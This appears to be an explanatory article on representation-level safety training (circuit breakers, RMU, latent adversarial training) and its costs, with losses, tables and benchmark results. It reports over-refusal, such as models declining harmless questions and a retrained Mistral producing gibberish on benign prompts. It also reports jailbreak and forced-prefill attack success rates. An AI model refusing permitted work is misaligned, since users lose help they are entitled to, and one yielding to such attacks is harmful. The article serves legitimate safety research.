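# Capability costs and over-refusal from representation-level safety training

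## What is representation-level safety training, and what can it cost?

Representation-level safety training is a family of methods that make a language model safer by changing its internal activity between input and output. Ordinary safety training works on the output. Developers give the model harmful requests and adjust it until it refuses. People have found many ways around such refusals (jailbreaks), and once a jailbreak works, the model can still produce the harmful material. Representation-level methods instead target the internal activity that accompanies harmful material. They scramble it, redirect it, or train the model to behave safely even when something pushes that activity toward harm. They also try to leave the model's activity on ordinary text unchanged. Where they fail to do so, users with harmless requests can get worse answers or unnecessary refusals. Most of the evidence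 on the size of these effects comes from open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024.

### Representations, layers and fine-tuning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which in models of this size is a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through about thirty layers. Each layer updates the vectors from the layer below, mixing in information from earlier tokens. A token's *representation* at a given layer is the vector of activations that the model computes for it there. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the representations at the top layer.

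Passages on similar subjects tend to have representations that point in similar directions. A developer can therefore target a subject without listing every sentence about it, but it is hard to do so without also affecting related subjects.

The model's weights are the billions of stored numbers that turn one layer's vectors into the next. They stay constant while people use the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. The developer defines a *loss*, a number that is high when the model does something unwanted, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower it. Most fine-tuning computes the loss from the model's output, but the two central methods below instead compute it from the representations at one or two chosen layers.

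Both methods use two collections of text. The *harmful set* holds the examples whose representations the training should disrupt; some papers call it the circuit breaker set or the forget set. The *retain set* holds examples on which the model should stay as it was. At each step, training runs a batch from each set through two copies of the model, the original with its weights frozen and the copy under training, and adds up two losses:

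$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{harm}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + w_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term falls as the representations of harmful text move away from their original values, while the second rises with any change in the representations of retained text. The weights $w$ set how much each term counts relative to the other.

### The circuit breaker loss

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to interrupt a model in the middle of a harmful answer, whatever trick had started it. Their harmful set consists of short harmful requests and harmful answers, which they had an uncensored model write. Their technique, *representation rerouting* (RR), makes the representations of such text orthogonal, that is perpendicular, to what they were in the original model. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a retained text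 $x_r$ the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(x_s),\, h_\theta(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_0(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r)\rVert_2$$

Here $h_0(x)$ is the representation of a text in the original model, and $h_\theta(x)$ is its representation in the model under training, whose weights are $\theta$. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ stands for the ordinary (L2) length of a vector, so the retain loss is the distance between $h_0(x)$ and $h_\theta(x)$. The cosine similarity $\cos(a,b) = a\cdot b / (\lVert a\rVert_2 \lVert b\rVert_2)$ equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

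The two loss weights change during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the harmful term has weight $\alpha(1 - t/2T)$ and the retain term has weight $\alpha t/2T$. Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for 150 steps with $\alpha = 10$. The weights therefore start near 10 and 0 and finish at 5 and 5, so training emphasizes disruption at first and gives more weight to repair later. They applied the harmful loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained only LoRA adapters, small matrices added alongside the model's original weights, in layers 0 to 20.

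### The RMU loss

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had a different aim. They wanted to remove hazardous knowledge, so that even a successful jailbreak would find nothing to extract. Their harmful set contains no requests or answers at all. It is domain text: biology papers from the database PubMed, and passages on cybersecurity from the code-hosting site GitHub. Their method, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), pushes the representations of this text toward a fixed random vector:

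$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The sums run over the tokens $t$ of a text, $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the forget text $x_f$ and the retain text $x_r$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the texts in a set. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector with no negative entries, fixed throughout training. The number $c$ sets the length of the target, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain loss. (In circuit breaker training, $\alpha$ scales both losses together, so its values in the two papers are not comparable.) Li and colleagues compute the loss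 at a single layer and update the weights of that layer and the two below it.

RMU uses a long random vector because their experiments suggested that when early layers produce unusually large activations, later layers have trouble processing them. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives $c = 7.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$ for RMU on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. The best $\alpha$ seems to vary a great deal from model to model. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), Atil, Gupta and Passonneau let an algorithm adjust $\alpha$ during training. In their experiments on toxic language, which used a modified loss, $\alpha$ ended at 0.41 for one model and 78 for another.

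### What the losses reward, in two dimensions

Suppose a harmful text's original representation is (3, 4), a vector of length 5. For RMU, let $\mathbf{u}$ = (0.8, 0.6) and $c$ = 10, so the target is (8, 6). The table gives the loss on this text for several representations it might have after training.

| New representation | What happened to it | Circuit breaker loss | RMU forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
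| (3, 4) | nothing | 1 | 29 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | shrank to a tenth | 1 | 90.65 |
| (4, −3) | turned by a right angle | 0 | 97 |
| (40, −30) | turned by a right angle and grew tenfold | 0 | 2,320 |
| (−3, −4) | reversed | 0 | 221 |
| (4, 3) | turned to the direction of $\mathbf{u}$, same length | 0.96 | 25 |
| (8, 6) | reached the RMU target | 0.96 | 0 |

The circuit breaker loss depends only on the vector's direction, so changing its length has no effect. The loss reaches zero when the vector is at a right angle to the original, and because of the ReLU, turning it further doesn't lower the loss. Any perpendicular direction will do, and a space of thousands of dimensions has an enormous number of them. RMU's loss is lowest at exactly one point, so a vector with the right direction but the wrong length still scores badly. For example, (4, 3) is hardly better than no change.

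The two-dimensional picture exaggerates the conflict between the two losses. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are usually nearly perpendicular, so a representation that reached RMU's random target would usually do well on the circuit breaker loss too. Zou and colleagues also observed that the length of harmful representations often grows dramatically after circuit breaking, though their loss does not reward this. They preferred the cosine loss because RMU's loss needs careful tuning of the target length and did not converge in their comparison.

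The retain losses also differ, but less. The circuit breaker version penalizes the distance a harmless representation moves, while the RMU version penalizes the square of that distance. If a representation moves from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.4), a distance of 0.5, the circuit breaker loss is 0.5 and the RMU loss is 0.25. For a move of length 2, the losses are 2 and 4. Squaring therefore reduces the penalty for moves shorter than 1 and increases it for longer ones. Both versions penalize changes in length as well as direction, which Atil and colleagues think is a mistake. Their variant of RMU uses cosines in both terms, on the hypothesis that the important information is in the direction and that a harmless text can tolerate some change in scale.

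The plane also shows how side effects arise. The simplest way to satisfy the circuit breaker loss on (3, 4) is to rotate the whole plane 90 degrees clockwise, which moves that point to (4, −3). The same rotation moves a harmless text from (3, 3.5) to (3.5, −3), about 6.5 units away. The retain loss penalises this shift only if the retain set contains that text or a similar one. A real network isn't limited to rotating the plane and can learn to treat close neighbours differently, but it needs both harmful and harmless examples to learn from. Such neighbours are common within a single field. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* reports that harmful and benign samples from the same domain activate highly shared regions of representation space.

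### Latent adversarial training

A third method, *latent adversarial training*, leaves the harmful representations in place and trains the model to behave safely while an adversary perturbs its representations toward unsafe behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, begin with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. An inner loop searches for a vector of limited length that, when added to the representations of the request, makes the harmful answer as likely as possible. An outer step then changes the weights so that the model produces the refusal despite the perturbation. In their jailbreak experiments, they perturbed four layers at once (8, 16, 24 and 30). This is the targeted form; in the older, untargeted form, the adversary only tries to make the good answer unlikely. Benign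 conversations serve as a retain set. The developer either alternates the adversarial steps with ordinary training on those conversations or adds a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities on them close to the original model's. Because the loss rewards refusals under perturbation and never rewards scrambled representations, over-refusal is the side effect one would look for first.

### Four costs

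Representation-level safety training can damage a model in at least four ways, and a paper that reports on one may provide little information about the others.

*Lower general capability* means that the model gets worse at tasks unrelated to the harmful set. For example, it might make an arithmetic mistake that the original model did not make when splitting a restaurant bill between seven people, one of whom did not drink.

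*Over-refusal* means declining, or otherwise failing to answer, a harmless request. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model refusing to explain what harm meth does to the human body, which is information found in health leaflets. The question is a *boundary-safe prompt*, a harmless request that shares words or topics with harmful ones.

*Degraded text* is harder to count. For example, a teacher might ask for a letter to parents about head lice and get one that starts well, then repeats the same half-sentence or breaks down into fragments. Zou and colleagues aimed to send harmful processes toward "incoherent or refusal representations", so gibberish is an intended response to a request for a bomb recipe but a fault in the teacher's letter.

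*Lost adjacent knowledge* is the loss of legitimate knowledge close to the targeted domain. For example, a nursing student might ask how the influenza virus gets into a cell and get a fluent but wrong answer from a model that answered correctly before the training. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels to decide what the training should remove. The model should keep general knowledge, such as general biology and the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. It should lose expert knowledge, such as how to reconstruct viruses from their genetic sequence, and they hope that this also removes the third level, actual weapon recipes. They concede that much scientific knowledge is useful to both defenders and attackers, especially in cybersecurity. They did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

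A model can show one of these costs and pass every test for the others, partly because of how the tests are designed. On a multiple-choice test, evaluators usually take the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The model writes nothing, so it can't refuse or ramble. Few of the questions resemble the harmful set, so they may never trigger the disruption that a borderline question would. An average score can also hide large losses in a few subjects. MMLU, the most common of these tests, covers 57 subjects. If all of them counted equally, the overall score would fall by only 1.2 points if scores in two subjects dropped from 60% to 25%, which is what random guessing would get.

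A refusal also doesn't imply that the knowledge is gone. A model may decline the question about meth and still pick the right answer when the same fact turns up in a quiz. Getting an answer instead of a refusal, as the nursing student did, doesn't show that the knowledge is intact either. Many evaluations detect refusals only by searching for stock phrases of apology, so they can miss the failure entirely when a model replies with gibberish. To catch such replies, Zou and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is, and counted high perplexity as a sign of refusal.

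### The tests

The measurements in the literature rest on a small stock of tests.

| Test | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | general knowledge; single subjects, such as virology, also serve for adjacent knowledge |
| MT-Bench | conversations of more than one turn, which another model grades | fluency and following instructions |
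| GSM8K | school-level word problems in mathematics | arithmetic reasoning |
| HumanEval | short programming tasks, with automatic checks of the code | coding |
| WMDP | 3,668 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical hazards | the knowledge that unlearning should remove, so lower is better |
| XSTest | safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones | over-refusal |
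| OKTest | safe questions that contain harmful-sounding words | over-refusal |
| OR-Bench | a large machine-written collection of harmless requests that look risky | over-refusal |
| PHTest | machine-written "pseudo-harmful" prompts, harmless but easy to mistake | over-refusal |
| FalseReject | harmless requests that look toxic, over many safety topics | over-refusal |
| WildChat samples | real requests from logs of conversations with ChatGPT; Zou and colleagues took 500 non-toxic ones in English | over-refusal in ordinary use |

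The last line is a different kind of item from the five above it. *XSTest* (2023) and its successors deliberately collect boundary-safe prompts, which are rare in samples of real traffic. A model can therefore refuse often on XSTest but rarely on WildChat.

Safety is usually measured by the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that succeed. A low ASR means little on its own, because a model that refused every prompt would score zero. Lu and colleagues warn that heavy over-refusal makes a low ASR untrustworthy for this reason. Each safety score therefore needs to be paired with a score for capability loss or over-refusal, taken from the same trained model at the same setting. Such a pair is called an *operating point*. A developer can usually make a model safer by training longer or shifting the weights in the loss, but this also increases capability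 loss or over-refusal. The points that one method produces as its strength varies make up its *tradeoff curve*. The curve is needed because a single operating point cannot distinguish a better method from the same method at a gentler setting. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) builds such curves by running each method, including RMU, at four to six settings on each of six models and keeping the best combinations of forgetting and retention.

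## How does the choice of retain data decide what the model keeps?

The operating point depends on the texts in the retain set as well as the strength of the training, because the retain loss is averaged over only those texts. If a change to the weights leaves the model's representations of those texts unchanged, the retain loss stays at zero, no matter how the change affects its representations of other text.

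A toy layer with three-dimensional vectors shows what the retain loss protects. Suppose the layer is linear and at first passes its input through unchanged. The retain set holds two texts, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the harmful text is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Training can multiply the third coordinate by −0.5625 and leave the other two alone. Both retained texts then stay the same, and the harmful text moves to (0, 0.6, −0.45), which is perpendicular to its original vector, so both circuit breaker losses are zero.

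Two harmless texts that were in neither set move by very different amounts. The first, (0.6, 0.8, 0), is a mixture of the two retained texts, so it doesn't move. The second, (0, 0.8, 0.6), is close to the harmful text (cosine similarity 0.96). It moves to (0, 0.8, −0.3375), a distance of 0.94, nearly its own length.

Adding the second text to the retain set would protect it, but in three dimensions it would also protect the harmful text, because a linear layer that keeps all three retained vectors fixed keeps every vector fixed. Real models have thousands of dimensions and nonlinear layers, so the conflict between keeping retained text fixed and changing harmful text is rarely total. The toy layer still suggests that a model should keep its ability on ordinary text far from the harmful set even with few retain examples of that text. Retain examples close to the harmful set should preserve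 the most capability, but may also reduce safety somewhat.

An experiment on RMU fits the first half of this claim well. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. In one version, the retain set held only 125 questions on closely related topics, such as other space missions. They then tested the model on questions it had not been trained on.

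| Type of question | In the retain set? | Original model, % correct | After RMU, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle Challenger itself, apart from the disaster | no | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Closely related topics | yes | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| More distant topics | no | 47.6 | 44.8 |
| Words from the disaster in an unrelated context | no | 70.0 | 56.0 |
| Same form of question, unrelated subject | no | 36.0 | 34.0 |
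| General knowledge | no | 86.0 | 84.0 |

After RMU, the model kept the topics that the retain set covered and most of the distant topics, even though the retain set had no examples of those. It lost every fact about the shuttle itself, the subject nearest to the target. That category has only about 25 questions, but the drop from roughly 11 correct answers to none is too large to be noise. RMU also failed to remove the disaster facts thoroughly. Direct questions recovered only 4% of them, but reversed questions, which state the fact and ask for the event, recovered all of them.

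According to Peleg and colleagues, the underlying problem is that a developer can list what the model should forget but not what it should keep, which is "everything else". In practice, the retain set therefore determines how much the model forgets.

### The circuit breaker recipe

Zou and colleagues built the retain set for their language models from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations that represents ordinary use, and XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble harmful ones. For Llama-3, they added extra examples of refusals.

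Llama-3 needs refusals in its retain data because it had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The circuit breaker loss applies to the user's request as well as the harmful answer, so training can disrupt the model's representation of the request and therefore its ability to decline politely. For the same reason, the researchers deleted the request from some harmful examples and kept only the answer, which resembles the point after a jailbreak has got past the refusal. They took neither step with their other language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, because its developers had not trained it to refuse.

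The loss weights shift gradually from disruption toward repair, which determines when the retain set has its effect. The table gives the weights for Llama-3, where α is 10.

| Step | Weight on harmful loss | Weight on retain loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.97 | 0.03 | 299 to 1 |
| 30 | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3 to 1 |
| 120 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 | 1 to 1 |

The two weights always add up to 10, and the retain weight never exceeds the harmful weight. The retain loss needs little weight at the start because the model begins as an exact copy of the original, so that loss is zero. The representations of harmless text shift more as the harmful loss falls, but by then the retain weight has grown. For Mistral, Zou and colleagues set α to 5, which halves every weight in the table without changing the ratios.

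With a batch size of 16, the model processes at most 2,400 retained texts during training, which takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Anything else the model keeps depends on protection generalising from those texts. Zou and colleagues found that even a limited number of examples generalises beyond the training data, but that results usually improve when the data match the domains to be disrupted and those to be retained.

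They followed this advice with new kinds of model. They added harmless conversations about images to the retain set for a model that handles images, and ordinary function calls for an agent, a model that acts by calling software functions. The agent scored 74.8 on a function-calling benchmark before circuit breaking and 76.0 after. They don't report results for an agent trained without these calls, so it's unclear how much the calls contributed.

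### Removing the refusal examples

For Llama-3, they did report results without the extra refusals. With refusals in the retain set, the average attack success rate over six attacks was 2.5% and the MT-Bench score was 8.0, close to the original model's 8.05. Without them, the attack success rate fell to 0.6%, but the MT-Bench score fell too. Removing the refusals from the retain set made the model safer but worse at conversation, which is also what one would expect from lowering the weight on the retain loss.

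It's a little surprising that refusals in the retain data protect MT-Bench scores, since the benchmark's conversations are harmless and give the model no reason to refuse. One plausible explanation is that a refusal example begins with a harmful request, so it is very close to the harmful set. Holding its representations in place would then confine the disruption to harmful answers and stop it from spreading to requests in general. A simpler explanation is that more retain data of any kind would have helped. Telling these apart would require replacing the refusals with the same number of ordinary conversations. Each version also has only one score, so part of the difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

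### Circuit breakers with and without XSTest

Using XSTest as retain data creates a problem that using UltraChat does not, because other researchers measure over-refusal with XSTest, and the circuit breaker models that Zou and colleagues released had already been trained on it. To compare their own method fairly with circuit breakers, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, repeated the circuit breaker training on the same two base models without XSTest in the retain set. They measured compliance on the safe XSTest prompts, using an automatic grader to detect refusals, and measured safety on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful behaviours, under four kinds of attack.

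The Llama model trained without XSTest complied with slightly fewer of the safe prompts than the released version. Mistral's compliance dropped drastically. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the retrained Mistral learning to output gibberish as a defence, which it also did on harmless prompts.

The Mistral result suggests that a modest number of borderline prompts in the retain set can do much to keep the model usable near the boundary, which UltraChat alone evidently did not do. Llama may have degraded less because its retain set still contained the extra refusals, which also lie near the harmful set, whereas Mistral's retain set no longer had any such examples. But the two models also differed in α and in their earlier safety training, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

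The experiment also shows why an XSTest score for the released models deserves little trust. The score measures how well training preserved the model's behavior on those particular prompts. A user's new question, such as how to kill a Python process, might get the same protection or none. One could test this by putting half of XSTest in the retain set and evaluating on the other half. Kim and colleagues removed all of XSTest from the retain set, so their comparison can't show whether the model learned a general boundary or was protected only on the listed prompts.

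The comparison is also weak because the models with XSTest are Zou and colleagues' released models, while Kim and colleagues trained the models without it. Any other difference between the two training runs would look like an effect of XSTest. This is a bigger worry for Mistral because its result is so extreme. Training a Mistral model with XSTest, using the same code as for the model without it, would settle whether XSTest is responsible.

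Peleg and colleagues compared scores on questions used in training with scores on new questions for several unlearning methods. One of them, NPO, works on the model's output, and in their setup it also trained the model on the correct answers to the retain questions. The model's score rose from 27.7% to 76.5% on paraphrases of those questions but fell from 36.0% to 20.8% on new questions about the same topics. Someone who tested only the paraphrases would have concluded that the training had improved the model's knowledge.

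RMU showed no such inflation, and scored 26.1% on the paraphrases. Its retain loss penalizes changes from the original model and doesn't teach it new answers. The circuit breaker retain loss works the same way, so including XSTest in the retain set probably can't raise a model's compliance far above the original model's, but it can hide a drop in compliance.

### General text and text from the same field

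Unlearning methods have tended to use broader retain text, often WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) combines WikiText, which should preserve general ability, with text close to the forget set, which should preserve behaviour close to the target. For WMDP, the nearby text is benign academic papers. The combination replaces the complete retain set, which is often unavailable because of storage, privacy or access limits.

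Using only WikiText as retain data seems to preserve general ability fairly well, but not the ability to answer harmless questions that appear alongside hazardous ones. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with WikiText as the retain text, and the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 56.5%. When they placed a WMDP item before each MMLU question and scored only the answer to the harmless MMLU question, the original model scored 55.9% and the RMU model 29.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

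WikiText does not explain all of this. RA², the method Ling and colleagues propose, also used WikiText, reached a similar MMLU score (56.6%) and still got 42.2% on the mixed questions. RMU sends harmful representations toward a random vector, whereas RA² sends each one toward nearby representations of retained text, so that later layers receive something they can process. The capabilities a retain set protects therefore also depend on where the method sends harmful representations.

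Ling and colleagues also varied parts of RA² one at a time, again on Zephyr-7B.

| Version of RA² | MMLU, % | MMLU after a WMDP item, % |
|---|---|---|
| Default (retain weight 260, 5,000 reference vectors from retained text) | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| Retain weight 80 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| Retain weight 0 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| 512 reference vectors | 56.6 | 37.7 |

With no retain loss, the model performs close to chance on everything. A retain-loss weight of 80 restores almost all of the ordinary MMLU score but hardly any of the performance on topics near the target. Cutting the number of reference vectors, the landing points that RA² takes from retained text, to about a tenth shows the same pattern, leaving MMLU unchanged but lowering the score on the mixed questions by 5.3 points.

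MMLU is a poor test of whether a retain set is good enough. Across the three versions with a retain loss, MMLU scores stayed between 55.3% and 56.6%, while scores on the mixed questions ranged from 29.3% to 43.0%.

### Which retained examples matter most

A fair comparison of different kinds of retain data would change only the retain set and keep the method and the harmful set fixed. Few studies do this, and most of those that do use methods that work on the model's output, so their results may not fully apply to circuit breakers or RMU.

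Peleg and colleagues compared their narrow retain set with a broader one that added facts about the shuttle, questions with the same form as the forget questions, questions that reuse their words, and general knowledge. With the broader data, the average score on questions the model should still answer rose from 46.9% to 49.8% for RMU and from 23.8% to 45.2% for GradDiff, a simple output-level method. The original model scored 51.1%. But the broader data also added reversed questions to the forget set, so the gains can't be attributed to the retain data alone.

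Their cleaner test uses JensUn++, their own output-level method, which trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten topic. They removed one component of the retain set at a time and adjusted training length so every version processed the same number of samples.

| Removed from the retain set | Average on all questions to keep, % | Same form, % | Same words, % | General knowledge, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
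| nothing | 50.5 | 32 | 62 | 88 |
| questions with the same form | 48.5 | 30 | 64 | 86 |
| questions with the same words | 49.5 | 31 | 68 | 85 |
| general knowledge | 50.0 | 33 | 66 | 86 |

These effects are small. Removing the general knowledge questions lowered scores by half a point on average and left the general knowledge score at 86%, the same as the original model's. Removing the questions with shared words raised the score on such questions. Peleg and colleagues suggest that this component matters little because other retained questions, such as those about the shuttle, already contain words like "Challenger". Removing the questions with the same form had the largest effect, a loss of 2 points, mostly from other categories.

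Some independent evidence supports the importance of form. Bushipaka et al. (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, distinguish three kinds of neighbour to a forgotten fact. Direct neighbours are entities immediately linked to it. Indirect neighbours only share a context with it, as Petrarch does with the Italian humanist Benedetto Varchi. Syntactic neighbours are questions with the same structure. According to earlier work they cite, unlearning damages syntactic neighbours most, because the training data consist of questions and answers. If so, form should matter more for circuit breakers, whose harmful set consists of requests and answers, than for RMU, which trains on biology papers and other domain text.

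The arrangement of the retain data can matter as much as its content. The JensUn++ experiments normally pair each retained question with a forget question of the same type during training. When Peleg and colleagues broke up these pairs, the average score fell from 50.5% to 48.0%, a larger drop than from removing any one component. Pairing also improved the other methods they tested, plausibly because the model can tell matched questions apart only by their content.

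Kim and colleagues found that training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones need not make a model less safe. Their method trains a model of 1.5 billion parameters to reason before it answers, by rewarding safe and helpful output. The harmless part of their training data mixed ordinary instructions with prompts from OR-Bench, which look risky but are not. Including the OR-Bench prompts reduced refusals on XSTest while maintaining safety. In the Llama-3 ablation, by contrast, the added refusals raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 2.5%.

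The content of the close examples may explain part of the difference. An OR-Bench prompt resembles a harmful request but is harmless, so the model can learn to tell the two apart. A retained refusal contains an actual harmful request, which is what the other loss disrupts. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) tests an extreme version of this overlap on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. Forgetting is harder when the retain set includes paraphrases of the forget data than when the retain data is dissimilar, as one would expect when one loss preserves the same facts that the other is meant to remove.

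The retain data can also come from a different subject than the test data. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) tries this with a method that projects representations, using language science and social science as the two subjects. After four successive rounds of unlearning, the method's combined score for forgetting and retention averaged 0.814, against 0.693 for the best competing method. So protection can carry over from one subject to another, at least for this method, but a comparison between methods doesn't show how much the mismatch between subjects lowered the score.

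*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) removed answers to science questions from a model and tested it on commonsense and open-book questions. It found that existing unlearning methods did not work effectively with limited retained data, and that they needed enough data from the kinds of task that unlearning affects most. Those data are often the hardest to get, because unlearning requests tend to concern private information, rare behaviours or specialised knowledge. Even ordinary retain sets take work to assemble. *CURaTE* (2026) counts between 150 and 3,800 retained examples for each of four unlearning benchmarks. It proposes a method that needs none, partly because collecting them delays the removal of material from a model already in use.

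## How much general capability is lost on standard benchmarks?

In the best-known study, from 2024, Zou and colleagues found almost no loss. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 and the average over six other benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 68.3. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and a grading model scores each answer out of 10, so a drop of 0.05 is a total of 8 points across 160 answers.

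The result for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 was similar. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 7.53, and the six-benchmark average stayed at 65.4. Zou and colleagues report a capability loss of less than 1%, which is true of the averages but not of every benchmark. The six benchmarks leave out coding and tool use, where a later study of a different method found much larger losses.

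### What the averages hide

The table gives the scores before and after circuit breaking, in percent.

| Benchmark | Task | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | knowledge questions in 57 subjects | 65.6 → 65.0 | 59.1 → 58.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science questions | 62.0 → 61.4 | 62.3 → 62.4 |
| HellaSwag | picking the likeliest continuation of a passage | 78.6 → 76.8 | 84.8 → 82.6 |
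| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common misconceptions | 51.7 → 51.7 | 66.8 → 67.0 |
| Winogrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 75.9 → 76.7 | 76.8 → 77.4 |
| GSM8K | word problems in mathematics | 78.6 → 78.5 | 42.9 → 44.1 |

HellaSwag scores fell by 1.8 points for Llama and 2.2 points for Mistral. Mistral's average barely changed because the other five benchmarks had a net gain of 1.9 points. The total change across all six was −0.3 points, or −0.05 per benchmark.

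The small HellaSwag drop is probably real, but most of the gains that offset it and keep Mistral's average stable could be noise. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 0.6 points. The two drops are three and four times that size. ARC-Challenge, Winogrande and GSM8K have only about 1,200 to 1,300 questions each, so differences of a point or so can easily arise by chance.

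The loss may appear on HellaSwag because its scores depend on the probabilities of whole endings written in ordinary prose. A slight decline in how well the model predicts running text could therefore lower HellaSwag scores, but it would not show up on MMLU, where scores depend only on the probabilities of four letters. ARC-Challenge is scored much like HellaSwag, but it has too few questions to reveal a 2-point drop reliably. A loss of this size is small, and it's hard to say whether a user would notice it.

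Circuit breakers also caused little loss of capability in the two other settings that Zou and colleagues tried. A model that handles images fell from 34.7 to 34.2 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, and rose from 79.2 to 79.3 on LLaVA-Wild, which tests conversation about images. The agent's function-calling score rose slightly, as described above.

In both settings, the researchers also tried instructing the original model to avoid harmful responses. This safety prompt lowered benchmark scores more than circuit breakers did, from 79.2 to 75.9 on LLaVA-Wild and from 74.8 to 72.0 on function calling. It was also much less effective at preventing harmful responses. When an attacker forced the agent to begin its answer with a function call, the original model complied with 82% of harmful requests, the prompted model with 78% and the circuit breaker model with 14%.

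Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. It scored 8.21 on MT-Bench and averaged 71.9 on the six benchmarks, above the original model on both. The other changes may have raised these scores by more than the circuit breakers lowered them, so the results don't show that circuit breakers work without reducing capability.

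### Trading capability for safety

The researchers also trained Mistral with different losses for the harmful set and found a clear tradeoff. The attack success rates are averages over six attacks.

| Model and loss | Attack success rate, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, rerouting loss | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral, RMU loss | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3, rerouting loss | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3, new random vector at each step | 9.7 | 8.0 |

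Training Mistral with the RMU loss instead of the rerouting loss cut successful attacks by more than half, but it lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.4, eight times as much as circuit breaking lowered Llama's. A developer who worried mainly about attacks could reasonably prefer the RMU version, and one building a general assistant could prefer the rerouting version.

These two results can't show which loss is better, because each covers only one training setting. Stronger training with the rerouting loss might also have reached 2.8% at an MT-Bench score of 7.1, or done better.

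The ranking of the losses depends on the model. Rerouting has a clearer advantage on Llama-3, where the RMU loss did not converge. A variant that pushes representations toward a new random vector at each step did converge, but almost four times as many attacks succeeded as with rerouting at the same MT-Bench score. On Mistral, the same variant had a slightly lower attack success rate than rerouting (6.1%), although Zou and colleagues report that losses with random vectors also reduced Mistral's capabilities.

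Developers can sometimes make a model safer without making it less capable. Deleting the request from some of Llama's harmful examples, as described above, lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%, and Zou and colleagues report that capabilities were maintained. Better harmful data therefore seems to have improved the tradeoff between safety and capability, whereas changing the loss on Mistral may only have traded one for the other.

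### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds, so their results include error estimates. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they compared ordinary refusal training with a version that adds two adversaries, one that perturbs the vectors entering the first layer and the latent adversary described above. All figures are percentages except the MT-Bench scores, which come from single-turn conversations and are on a scale from 0 to 1.

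| | Original | Refusal training | With both adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| MT-Bench | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
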